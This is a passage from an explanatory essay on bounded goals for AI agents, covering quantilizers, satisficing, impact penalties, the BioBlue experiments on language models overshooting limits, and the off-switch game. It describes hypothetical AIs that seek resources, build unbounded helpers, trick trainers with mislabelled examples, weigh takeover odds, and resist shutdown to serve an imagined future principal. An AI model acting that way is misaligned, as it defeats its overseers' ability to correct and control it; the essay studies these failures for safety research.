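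| q | Probability of a full cauldron | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the person) | 69% | £1 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | £2 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | £10 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | £100 |
| 0.0001 | 99.999% | £10,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from not forgetting, and it costs one extra pound. Lowering q further adds a lot of risk and very little reliability, until at 0.0001 the quantilizer floods the workshop every time, as a maximiser would. The example favours quantilizing because people quite often take an action that works much better than their average. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing is the best choice only when such actions exist, and that plain imitation is usually better otherwise.

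This also limits what the agent can do. Suppose a cure for some disease requires a plan that a person would try only one time in a billion. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose it at most one time in 100 million. To choose it reliably, the agent would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a billion times the ordinary amount of harm. Quantilizers are therefore much better suited to jobs that people already sometimes do well than to jobs that nobody knows how to do.

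According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense, but also found that it works badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of five successive choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as under γ, even though each choice looks fairly normal. Quantilizing whole plans instead would bring the limit back down to 10 times, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially and soon becomes too large to search. Taylor also found problems when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

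A satisficer might build a maximiser to do its job, because maximising is an effective way to clear a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under γ. But if engineers derived γ from the behaviour of people who routinely hand their work to powerful AI agents, delegation would be an ordinary action under γ.

A reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. It compares quantilizers with risk-averse AIs that get less value from each additional unit of what they want. Such an AI would prefer a safe, moderate payment to a risky attempt to seize everything. But it can still be an expected-utility maximiser, so it would still fetch a bucket worth very little to it if doing so had no downside.

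### Targets with an upper end

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, starts from a different objection to satisficing. An agent that needs at least a certain amount may still go for the maximum, because no amount counts as too much. SatisfIA's agents have "aspirations", which require some quantity to equal a target or stay within a range. One example on the project page is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

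The project's simplest algorithm makes an expected total equal a chosen value. In a version of its shopping example, an agent should bring home four apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two packs.

1. For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected number of apples it could lead to. These are 0 and 0 for staying at home, 3 and 6 for walking, and 2 and 4 for public transport.
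2. It gives each action its own target, as close to four as that range allows. Staying at home gets 0 and the other two get 4.
3. It picks an action with a target of at most four and an action with a target of at least four, and randomises between them so that the average is four. It may pick walking for both.
4. It carries the target over to the next situation and repeats the process.

If the agent walks, it needs an average of four apples from the market. It therefore buys two packs with probability 1/3 and one pack with probability 2/3:

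1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 4

SatisfIA proves that this procedure hits the target on average whenever the world model predicts correctly and the target is achievable. A maximiser would bring home six apples every time, and so might a satisficer that needed at least four.

SatisfIA points out that an agent can achieve a target average through extreme outcomes. An agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature on average could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Even in the shopping example, the agent never comes home with exactly four apples.

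For the cauldron, an upper limit is useful if it applies to the amount of water. If the owner of a 50-litre cauldron requires the broomstick to pour between 45 and 50 litres in total, with at least 95% probability, a flooded workshop no longer counts as success. An upper limit on the probability of success is much less useful. A range from 95% to 100% is equivalent to satisficing, and a ceiling of 97% would force a broomstick whose plan has a 99% chance of success to do nothing roughly once in fifty attempts. A limit on water also doesn't prevent surplus cameras.

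Usually only one or a few plans maximise a quantity, but a great many meet an aspiration. The SatisfIA project aims for agents to use that freedom to choose safer plans, but its toy examples show that this is difficult. In one, an agent has a week to end up with 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. A criterion meant to keep its actions moderate made it harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. A similar criterion made it do nothing for four days and then harvest the maximum on the last two. Both criteria took only the next step into account, and the project is working on criteria that cover later steps too.

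Two other limitations of SatisfIA matter more for powerful systems. It assumes that engineers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from whatever the agent learns, which rules out using a single large neural network as the whole agent. It also leaves open how to stop an agent from getting another agent to do the maximising.

### The car that must stay red

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a superintelligence would ever be satisfied enough to leave people alone. They published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger from superintelligent AI, in 2025, and its website answers readers' questions. One answer, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, considers an AI that cares only about a particular car being red. The argument runs roughly like this:

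1. The AI can never be completely certain that the car is red.
2. Someone might paint the car blue in the future, and the AI cares about that too.
3. With more energy and matter, it could check more carefully and build stronger defences around the car.
4. It cares about nothing else, so it has no reason to leave those resources to anyone.

It would therefore probably keep finding ways to spend more on the car.

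A deadline partly bounds a goal. If the goal is for a car to be red at noon on Friday, the AI has no reason to defend it on Saturday. But a maximiser would still spend every hour until noon making sure. A threshold for the probability of success removes the endless checking, but if the goal has no end date, the AI would still have reason to defend the car. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone repaints it. The chance that it stays red for a century is then only 37%, and an AI with a 95% threshold would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.05%. If the car has to stay red for ever, no constant yearly risk above zero is low enough.

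The red car argument does not apply to an agent with both a threshold and a deadline. A red car in a garage will very probably still be red on Friday, so the agent can leave it alone. The argument is therefore a good one against maximisers and goals without an end date, but not against the kind of task that Arbital describes.

Soares and Yudkowsky' broader argument concerns an AI with many preferences. People's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, and hardly anyone stockpiles canisters of it. But many people would keep improving the world for as long as they saw cheap and pleasant ways to do so. Someone with both preferences is, on the whole, never satisfied. The same would hold for an AI with ten preferences, nine of which it has satisfied completely, if the tenth still benefits from more resources r:

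U(r) = u₁ + … + u₉ + u₁₀(r)

If u₁₀ rises with r, so does the total. Soares and Yudkowsky expect a trained AI to have many messy preferences, so that at least one is likely to be hard or impossible to satisfy.

A deadline on filling the cauldron doesn't answer this, because it limits only one of the ten preferences. A threshold on the total would, but designers would then have to make the whole agent choose by that rule. Training can leave an agent with goals that nobody specified, as it did with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. The argument is therefore mainly about whether designers can give an agent a bounded goal and no other goals.

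Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* accepts that one ambitious preference can undo the benefit of an AI's other preferences being modest, but argues that satisfying the others is still useful. For example, if an AI wants a high score on each task, its developers could give it that score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If they offer it 99% of what it could get by other means, and it is 90% confident that they will keep their promise, then an AI with only preferences this easy to satisfy would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

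If an AI is moved 90% by easily satisfied preferences and 10% by ambitious ones, satisfying the first kind leaves the ambitious ones to drive its behavior, although the AI would still have a strong reason not to get caught. Redwood Research also accepts that this method won't work for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. Its disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky is mostly about what would be useful before AIs become that powerful.

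Soares and Yudkowsky add that an AI whose goals can be fully satisfied may still need a great deal of resources to satisfy them. An AI that needed only one solar system might well take ours, since it would start on Earth. A goal that concerns one kitchen would not require such resources, though the agent could still harm people as a side effect.

### Robust laziness

A satisficing agent is lazy in the sense that it does enough and then stops. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that laziness wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, even if companies could instil it. Their argument has three premises:

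1. A lazy agent cares about how hard it works itself, and not about how hard anything else works.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent could build a harder-working AI, or rewrite itself into one, about as easily as it could do the job.
3. It would have no objection to doing so.

A lazy AI might therefore produce one that isn't lazy. In their words, "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium."

A deadline doesn't prevent this, because a helper that the broomstick builds before the deadline may still exist after it. A threshold doesn't prevent it either. If the plan only needs a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, building a machine that will certainly fill it meets the threshold as easily as flooding does. A quantilizer does better if building such machines is rare under its base distribution.

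But the argument shows only that a lazy agent might build a helper. Carrying a bucket of water is far easier than designing an AI, so the second premise is false for the cauldron. It is more plausible for a job like curing cancer, which might be hard enough that an agent would want help. There is a wider dispute about whether hard but bounded jobs generally lead to open-ended subgoals.

Developers could try to train the tendency away. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes a hypothetical large international project that penalises an AI for doing more than a problem needs, or for persisting when the effort becomes too great. Soares and Yudkowsky predict that this would produce only "a surface patch" that would fail once developers had pushed the AI far enough to cure cancer. They also doubt that companies would try, since tenacious agents are more profitable.

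Their main reason is that planning has a simple and stable form, which is to push the world in some direction. A robustly lazy planner would have to push a little but not too much, build nothing that pushes harder, and not try too hard to get the amount exactly right. They describe the story of the lazy person with a servant as a simplification of this deeper point.

It is hard to know how much weight Soares and Yudkowsky's claim about deep structure deserves. A thermostat turns the heating off when the room is warm enough, so stopping isn't complicated in itself. They could answer that a thermostat doesn't plan, and that their claim is about minds capable of inventing cures and redesigning themselves. They appeal to a recurring lesson of past research on the problem, but they don't cite an experiment, and nobody has tested the claim by training a superintelligence to be lazy. The claim is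 a prediction, and it doesn't follow from the arguments about the car or the servant.

### Language models that overshoot

Experiments on existing models can test the more modest question of whether a model that understands an upper limit will keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) put two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in charge of very simple simulations. At each step, the model received the current numbers, the rewards for its last action and the full history so far, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps in every scenario.

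The scenarios about limits involve homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as its temperature near a healthy level. The model consumes food to hold a level near a target while random events push the level up and down. It can't consume a negative amount, so it has to wait if the level gets too high. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, includes an overall verdict for each model.

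| Scenario | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one level near its target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Divide ten units a step between two stocks with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed without a hint to balance them, mostly succeeded with one |
| Harvest a food supply that regrows | Partly failed | Partly failed |

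Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety benchmarks*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the failures because they begin at different steps and affect different quantities. They also note that some trials went well to the end, but a model that had gone wrong usually didn't recover.

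In one trial with two levels, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more for the second level, which ended 227 units above a target of 100. In another trial, it kept raising its consumption for the second level, to 325 units in a single step, and that level ended almost 11,000 units above the target.

The reward penalized this behavior, so the models weren't exploiting a flaw in its design. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, but a level outside the permitted band lost 10 points for every unit of distance from the target. Both numbers were shown to the model, yet at 227 above the target it was losing about 2,270 points a step to gain a few.

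Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake with the two stocks. In one trial without the hint, it shared the ten units fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it gave everything to the first stock. The stocks finished at 1,076 and 154. By the scenario's formula, that harvest was worth about 254 points, compared with about 337 for an even division. The model also received a growing penalty for the imbalance.

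Some details suggest that these failures came from the model continuing a series of numbers, though they look like runaway maximising. The supply of food was unlimited, so a model maximising consumption could have asked for a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead went from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35. In the harvesting scenario, it repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 long after there was any reason to. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list pattern repetition among several possible explanations, including a tendency to fall back on maximising, and don't claim to know the mechanism. The abstract of a later revision of *BioBlue* favours pattern repetition and leaves open why the runaway failures occur only with more than one objective.

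The prompts' wording doesn't explain that difference, because the prompts for one level and for two are almost identical. It may still contribute to the failures, since both prompts tell the model to "optimise for the best rewards", which isn't how people normally ask someone to keep a quantity within limits.

BioBlue used ten trials per scenario and two small models that are now old, so it can't establish how often current agents would fail. It is also weak evidence about Soares and Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerns much more capable minds. But it gives clear examples of models that kept to a limit for dozens of steps and then went far past it, despite feedback that they were doing badly. A short test would have missed some of these failures. Someone who wants a cauldron filled would be safer having a separate program switch the agent off at 1 pm than relying on the agent to stop on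 its own.

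## What a simple goal leaves out

An agent can pursue exactly the condition its designers stated, stop on time, and still wreck something they forgot to mention. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to save his elderly mother from a burning building. The pump can't process English, but it has scanners and can match patterns, so he holds up a photograph of her to select her whole body and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body high into the air.

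The goal was to increase an exact physical quantity, the distance between a body and a point. The scanners could measure this distance, and the pump increased it. The owner had asked only for distance, although he also wanted his mother to be alive, unburnt and not terrified.

He could try to fix the goal by ruling out futures in which the building's materials scatter, but then his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a Regret Button, and it makes any future in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely. But a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for the button, and his death prevents the press just as well as a good outcome would. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

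### Would a limit have saved her?

The owner's goal had no upper end, since more distance was always better. A bounded version might be "she is at least 50 metres from the centre within 20 minutes". An explosion would satisfy that too, but readers of the essay have objected that the pump would hardly ever need one. It only reweights futures that could have happened anyway:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (1 − reset probability of A) / (1 − reset probability of B)

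Suppose that without the pump there is a 5% chance that someone leads her out alive in time, a 0.5% chance that someone carries her out dead, and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her clear. If the pump resets every future that misses the target and no others, she comes out alive about 91% of the time and dead about 9% of the time, and an explosion throws her clear about once in 55,000 uses. With the original goal, an explosion that throws her 200 metres might be ten million times as likely to escape a reset as a live rescue that leaves her 50 metres away. The explosion would then be 200 times as likely as the rescue.

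So a limit removes most of the exotic dangers, for much the same reason that a quantilizer does. The ordinary danger that she leaves the building dead remains, because the goal is met whether she is alive or not. That danger would be much greater without the 20-minute deadline, since firefighters nearly always bring the body out eventually. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for a device that searches hard for the highest score, but it is too strong for one that picks among common outcomes.

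*Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, points out that language models give sensible advice about saving a grandmother from a fire. Yudkowsky had already added a note to his essay in 2024 explaining that it had always been about how much a machine would have to *want*, not what it could understand or predict. According to one answer, a model that solves problems the way people do avoids the trouble, but only while people use it that way. If engineers wire many copies into something like a large organisation, the copies in charge of the fire may lack the information that someone is inside, and may collapse the house to smother the flames.

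### Three attributes and one budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete goal is bound to do harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but a shared constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. The designers include only some of these attributes in the goal, and the agent maximizes its score.

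Take a village that puts an AI in charge of its reservoir. The villagers care about the household supply a, the flow of the river b and the reserve for fighting fires c. Each further unit of any of them uses up more of the budget than the last:

value to the villagers = a + b + c

budget: a² + b² + c² ≤ 81

(Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a budget of the same form, with four attributes, for a website that ranks posts.) The village starts with 3 for the supply and 6 each for the river and the reserve. The AI's goal covers only the supply, and in this example the AI takes equally from the river and the reserve.

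| Supply (the AI's score) | River and reserve, each | Value to the villagers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |

The villagers would be pleased at first, because the supply had been too low. After 5.2, they would lose more from the river and the reserve than they gained in their kitchens, but the AI's score would keep rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends at its lowest possible value. In the village that value is zero, which limits the damage. They also prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large if changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for people, and if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

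These proofs assume that a higher supply always scores better and that the agent maximizes its score. A bounded goal breaks both assumptions. If the villagers ask for a supply of at least 5, an AI that accepts any plan meeting that target has no reason to go on to 9, but it also has no reason to protect the river. It could choose a supply of 5 with 5.3 each for the river and the reserve, which is worth 15.6, or a supply of 5 with nothing for either, which is worth 5. A bounded goal can also be so demanding that the limit hardly matters. A supply of 8.9 leaves less than 2 of the budget's 81 units for the river and the reserve together.

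One remedy in the paper is to forbid the agent to change anything its goal doesn't mention. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for people, provided the score reflects how people value the attributes it mentions. In the village, this rule would stop the AI from doing anything, because the starting position already uses the whole budget. The rule works when part of the budget is unused. Starting from 3, 4 and 4, for example, the AI could raise the supply to 7 and the total from 11 to 15 without affecting the river. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent hold constant many things that nobody has written down. Their other remedy is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals, which works only if the agent doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

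### Indifference is no protection

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) examines the hope that an agent with a simple goal would ignore people altogether. Its model divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up the utility it gets from each one. The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility there is the same whatever happens, and people live in one such region.

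An agent will interfere even in a region it doesn't care about if two things are true. Some activity in the region must yield more resources than it uses, as a solar panel does over its lifetime. The agent must also be able to use the extra resources to do better elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then includes taking resources from the region. An agent that cares a little about the region will still take them if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

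Their example is a universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit from 0 to 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 0000, and doesn't care about the four bits in the human region. Using only its own bits, it can score at most 2, by burning two and flipping the other two. It therefore burns the human region's four bits instead, which gives it enough energy to flip all of its own and score 4.

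Suppose the agent instead has a bounded goal of at least two 1s, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can get the full score without outside energy, so the theorem no longer applies. But by a weaker theorem, at least one optimal plan still takes resources when the agent gives up nothing by taking them. The agent has no motive to either burn or spare the human region, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties.

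The bit universe also has no uncertainty. In a real workshop, more resources would nearly always make success slightly more likely, so a maximiser would again have a use for other people's things. The protection therefore depends on a limit in the rule for choosing plans, as it did for the broomstick, which always had a reason to add another bucket.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that a powerful agent would find the Earth not worth the trouble, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. This is a good reply to people who expect an ambitious machine to leave for the asteroids, but it is much weaker for an agent with a small task, such as lifting 45 litres of water by a metre, which takes about 440 joules.

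### Penalising change

Designers could try to fill the gap with a list of everything the agent must leave alone, but the owner of the Outcome Pump got nowhere with such a list. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a different hope, that "have few side effects" might be a much simpler idea than "have no bad side effects". An agent could then learn to leave a small footprint without learning what people value. An impact measure turns this into a penalty. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

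r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The most physical choice for d is plain distance, such as how far all the atoms are from where they would otherwise have been. But the weather is chaotic, so walking across a room can change the following year's storms. If every plan gets about the same enormous penalty, the penalty can't deter the agent from deliberately causing a hurricane.

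Designers could instead penalize the agent according to how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this penalty doesn't reflect the size of the damage. An agent that has broken one vase can never return to a world with all the vases intact, so it can break 99 more without increasing its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of access over all possible states. Breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty.

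*Towards a New Impact Measure* introduced a penalty for changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Call the best score it could achieve on goal g from state s its attainable utility V_g(s). The penalty is then

d = the average of |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)| over a list of other goals g

For example, the designers could give the cauldron-filling broomstick three other goals that it never has to pursue: sweeping the floor, fetching dry wood and ringing a bell. Before it starts, it could score 10 on each. If it floods the workshop, it could still score 10 on ringing the bell, but only 1 on sweeping and 4 on fetching wood, so d = (9 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 5. Even with β at 0.001, the penalty for flooding is 0.005, over fifty times the 0.00009 that flooding added to the chance of a full cauldron in the earlier example. So a decent impact measure can restrain even a maximiser, and the designers don't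 have to mention floods as long as they choose goals that a flood would spoil.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures on small grids. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. Agents took that route when they had no penalty or when their penalty measured only the difficulty of returning to the baseline. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

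### The wrong baseline

The obvious baseline for a safety penalty is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues put an agent in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, and with no penalty it mostly left the dish alone. Adding a penalty with this baseline, using either relative reachability or attainable utility, made the agent take the dish off the belt, because a customer eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state.

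Designers can instead compare the world with one in which the agent did nothing from the beginning. The customer eats in both cases, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But in another test, the agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls from the end and breaks. With no penalty, agents nearly always saved the vase and left it off the belt. With the do-nothing baseline, many versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing. A broomstick with this penalty might fill the cauldron by 1 pm and empty it at 1:01. In an example from Arbital, an agent cures cancer and then kills enough people to bring the death rate back to where it would have been.

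The baseline that did best on the grids compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized when it lifts the vase, and it gains nothing by putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this comparison fails for a car on a winding road. Doing nothing for a moment would crash the car, so spilling coffee over the seats doesn't count as damage by comparison.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that an agent should sometimes undo its effects. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping ought to close it, or the wind may knock over a vase. The one-step baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, but doesn't reduce the penalty if it then closes the door. With the longer do-nothing baseline, the agent would close the door, but it would also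 put a vase it had rescued from a conveyor belt back on the belt. They know of no baseline that avoids both mistakes. Opening the door was only a means, whereas keeping the vase unbroken was the purpose of the rescue, and the agent can't learn this difference from the physics of doors and vases. They argue that current impact measures still need some notion of value.

Arbital is a little more hopeful. If a task has only a few welcome consequences, such as more people being alive after a cure, the designers could exempt those by name and let the agent minimise its other effects. Even an imperfect measure of impact could be used to list a plan's largest effects for people to check. But the researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed another loophole when there are two agents. If each would take over the whole job if the other did nothing, each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference,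 even when the two together change a great deal.

Newer work applies the approach to language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the list of other goals with scores from several overseers, though someone must still choose the cautious baseline action. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do one another favours, some of which could harm a team that isn't there to object. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases designed as traps, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This was an easy case, because the researchers had already decided who could suffer and what counted as harm. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky's standard for success is a measure that detects changes to every variable "a human might care about" without constant false alarms, which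 would be hard to achieve using physics alone.

### Two strawberries and nothing else

Yudkowsky's strawberry challenge combines these problems. An AI must place on a particular plate two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, though not necessarily the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Copying at that level is far beyond ordinary horticulture, so the AI has to be very capable. Producing strawberries and not something else would show that its designers can direct it, and then doing nothing else would show that it stays within its task.

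The dispute is mostly about the words "nothing else". Critics point out that the atoms for the fruit must come from somewhere, and that the AI would probably have to invent new technology. Even if it did all its research in simulation, it would use electricity. One person sketched a way to do it without exotic machines, by growing the fruit off the plant and using light to correct individual cells, and guessed that it would take a thousand people a hundred years. A project of that size would have to affect more than two strawberries. One critic also doubted that "identical at the level of cells" is a scientific notion, but that seems fixable by specifying which cell types must match and how closely their positions must agree.

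Defenders answer that the AI shouldn't steer the large-scale state of the world or directly change it much. People could put everything it needs into a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and have it work there. Engineers could then measure the power that goes in and the heat and material that come out, which makes much of the "nothing else" condition physical. But a few micrograms of a new virus would hardly show up in those totals, while harmless warm air would dominate them. A rule that nothing solid may leave except the plate would need little judgement, but people would still have to decide what may be on the plate besides strawberries. Outside a sealed building, "nothing else" seems to be a human notion of inaction, and one sympathetic account of the challenge describes it in almost those terms.

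Another criticism is that a well-meaning AI would fail the strawberry test. About 155,000 people die every day, and an AI that cared about them would have to do nothing to help. If even a benevolent AI can't pass, the test may be harder than the problem it is meant to represent. The failure would still matter for a bounded goal. Designers rely on the limit because they aren't sure the AI's values are good, so they need to know whether it would break the limit for a cause it thought worthwhile.

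Critics also find the goal unnatural for a mind shaped by training. People can care about dogs, but it would be very hard to raise a child whose main value was copying a single strawberry. On this view, training builds planning habits that restart whenever they fit the situation. A mind that had worked out how to breed one puppy would see how to breed the next, and would want to survive to do it. An AI that fills the future with dogs would then be far easier to build than one that makes its strawberries and stops. This is a prediction based mainly on evidence from humans, but it is a reason not to rely on training alone to make an agent stop.

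Making two identical strawberries has no practical use, and one critic would prefer a test in which a simple robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. Observers could easily check whether it had affected anything outside the home. A defender of the strawberry task replies that the coffee test is much too easy, because the robot could be far less intelligent and people could follow every step or even steer it by remote control. The defender thinks the strawberry task is similar in kind and difficulty to the most promising "pivotal acts", single feats by a powerful AI that would greatly improve humanity's chances of surviving later ones. The two tests seem to measure different things. Engineers could use the coffee test to learn whether they can prevent ordinary side effects, such as a broken cup or a flooded kitchen, but they would need a much more capable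 machine to learn whether "do nothing else" still holds when the machine could do almost anything.

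## Whether human judgement can be kept out of the goal

A goal such as "this cauldron is 90% full by 1 pm" doesn't mention people, but people have to convey it to the agent, settle unclear cases, and correct the agent when something goes wrong. Each of these jobs arguably makes the goal indirect again.

### Goals that people convey by example

The argument about conveying goals has four steps:

1. Nobody can write a goal in the agent's own representation, because nobody knows what form that will take.
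2. Designers therefore have to convey the goal through examples or words.
3. What the examples or words mean depends on the people who gave them.
4. So the agent's goal depends on people, which makes it indirect.

The opening premise is false for a kitchen robot whose engineers wrote its world model by hand, or for a theorem stated in a proof checker's language. It seems right for large trained networks. The last step is weak, because how someone set a goal is a separate matter from what the goal specifies. In the 1790s French surveyors measured part of a meridian to define the metre, and an error made the platinum bar based on their work about 0.2 millimetres too short. People who later measured a table against the bar still learned about the table, not the surveyors, although the error remained in the unit.

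A category learned from a closed set of examples works the same way. In Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry are positive examples, and a yellow carrot is a negative one. "Red fruits" and "red objects" both fit. Once the learner settles on one of these rules, the agent can classify a red brick without consulting or modelling anyone. The goal is object-level, but the trainers' judgement and oversights are fixed in it. If the learner settled on the wrong rule, nothing the agent later learns about its trainers will correct it.

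The argument is much stronger if the trainers can still add labels. Suppose the agent gets a point for everything in its kitchen that falls in the category at the end of the day, and the kitchen contains five red fruits and 40 red tiles. Under "red fruits" it can score at most 5. If a trainer labels one tile as positive, only "red objects" still fits the labels, and the agent can score 45. This gives it a reason to paint seeds on a tile so that it looks like a fruit, and show it to a trainer. The agent's goal now depends on what people will do, which the agent can influence.

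An agent that ignored all new labels would have no such motive, but its trainers couldn't correct it either. A possible middle course, which Arbital lists as a research problem, is to get the agent to treat the category's boundaries as a historical fact about what its trainers meant, and today's labels as evidence of that fact. Tricking a trainer would then spoil the evidence without changing the fact. However, the fact is still about people, so the goal stays indirect for as long as the labels keep coming. A bounded request reduces the temptation to trick trainers either way. An agent that has to put three red fruits in a bowl, and accepts any plan that is likely enough to work, gains nothing from a wider category when there are already five red fruits in the kitchen.

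### Whom to ask

An agent that notices both rules doesn't always have to choose between them. If someone wants a positive example brought to the table, the agent can bring an apple, which satisfies both. But if someone wants every positive example cleared out of the kitchen, it has to know whether to remove the tiles. The obvious solution is to ask. But then the agent must know whom to ask, and must want that person's answer and not just any answer. That is a goal about people, and finding "the programmers" raises the same difficulties as finding diamonds:

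| Difficulty | Diamonds | The programmers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's physics changes | It finds quantum fields where it expected carbon atoms | It finds quantum fields where it expected people |
| The agent's variables are unlabelled | Which one tracks carbon? | Which one tracks the programmers? |
| There are borderline cases | Carbon-14 | An employee who left last month |
| Something can imitate the target | A photograph of a diamond | An approval sent from a stolen account |

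Christiano objects that an agent which learned to recognise people would still recognise them under new physics. This largely answers the first row but does little to address the last two.

Designers could define the programmers' answer as whatever arrives through a particular webcam or keyboard. The agent's goal would then be about its own inputs, and it could type the answers itself. Designers could instead define the programmers more generally, so that the agent still recognises them after someone replaces the webcam, but then it has to find them in its world model. Arbital recommends recording this as a dependency either way. It also suggests that the agent could find the programmers by searching for the agents that caused its code.

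The AI safety researcher Max Harms considers what might happen if an otherwise obedient AI misidentified the people it answers to. If it thinks it answers to Alice alone, instead of to Alice, Bob and Carol jointly, Alice can still tell it to shut down for repairs. If it thinks it answers to whoever produced its training data, and believes that this person no longer exists, it may shut itself down. A worse case is an AI that thinks it answers to a future, wiser Alice. It might resist when the present Alice tries to switch it off, so that it can serve the later one. Harms expects that a long talk with the real Alice would eventually persuade it to stop, but he has low confidence in these predictions and counts this among the weaker points of his proposal.

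The agent also has to work out what to ask. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things need to have brains, its programmers have lost interest. A partial remedy that engineers use with language models is to have the model generate many possible solutions to a task, then ask the question whose answer would tell it most about which one the user wants. With eight equally likely readings of a request, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while one that separates a single reading from the other seven yields about 0.54 bits. The method avoids questions about the wind when the wind makes no difference to any solution. But it ranks questions by how much they reduce the agent's uncertainty, without considering how much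 people would mind a mistake.

A bounded agent can often avoid asking. If every plan would meet the goal under some of its candidate categories but not others, it can stop and leave the plate empty. It doesn't need a concept of "programmer" to do this, and whoever finds the empty plate can rewrite the request. So the argument applies mainly to agents that must keep acting when the goal is unclear.

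### Accepting correction

The argument about correction is that an agent with a fixed object-level goal has no reason to let anyone change the goal or switch the agent off. The "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes this precise. An agent can act at once, or it can wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Then

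acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

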